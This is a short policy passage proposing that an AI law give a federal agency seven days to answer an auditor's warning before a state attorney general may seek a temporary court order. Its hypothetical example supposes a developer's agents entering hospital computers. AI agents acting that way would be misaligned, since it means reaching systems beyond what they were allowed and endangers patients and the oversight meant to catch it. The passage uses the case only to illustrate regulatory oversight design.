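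An AI law could use a much shorter period. Suppose an auditor warned the federal agency on 1 March 2027 that a developer's agents were entering hospital computers, and the agency had seven days to make a written finding. If it had made none by 8 March, a state attorney general with a copy of the warning could ask a court on 9 March to restrict the agents. The court's order would lapse once the agency made its finding, so the developer would not face conflicting orders for long. The agency might try to prevent states from going to court by sending an empty reply, so a finding should count only if the agency explains in it how serious the risk is and why.
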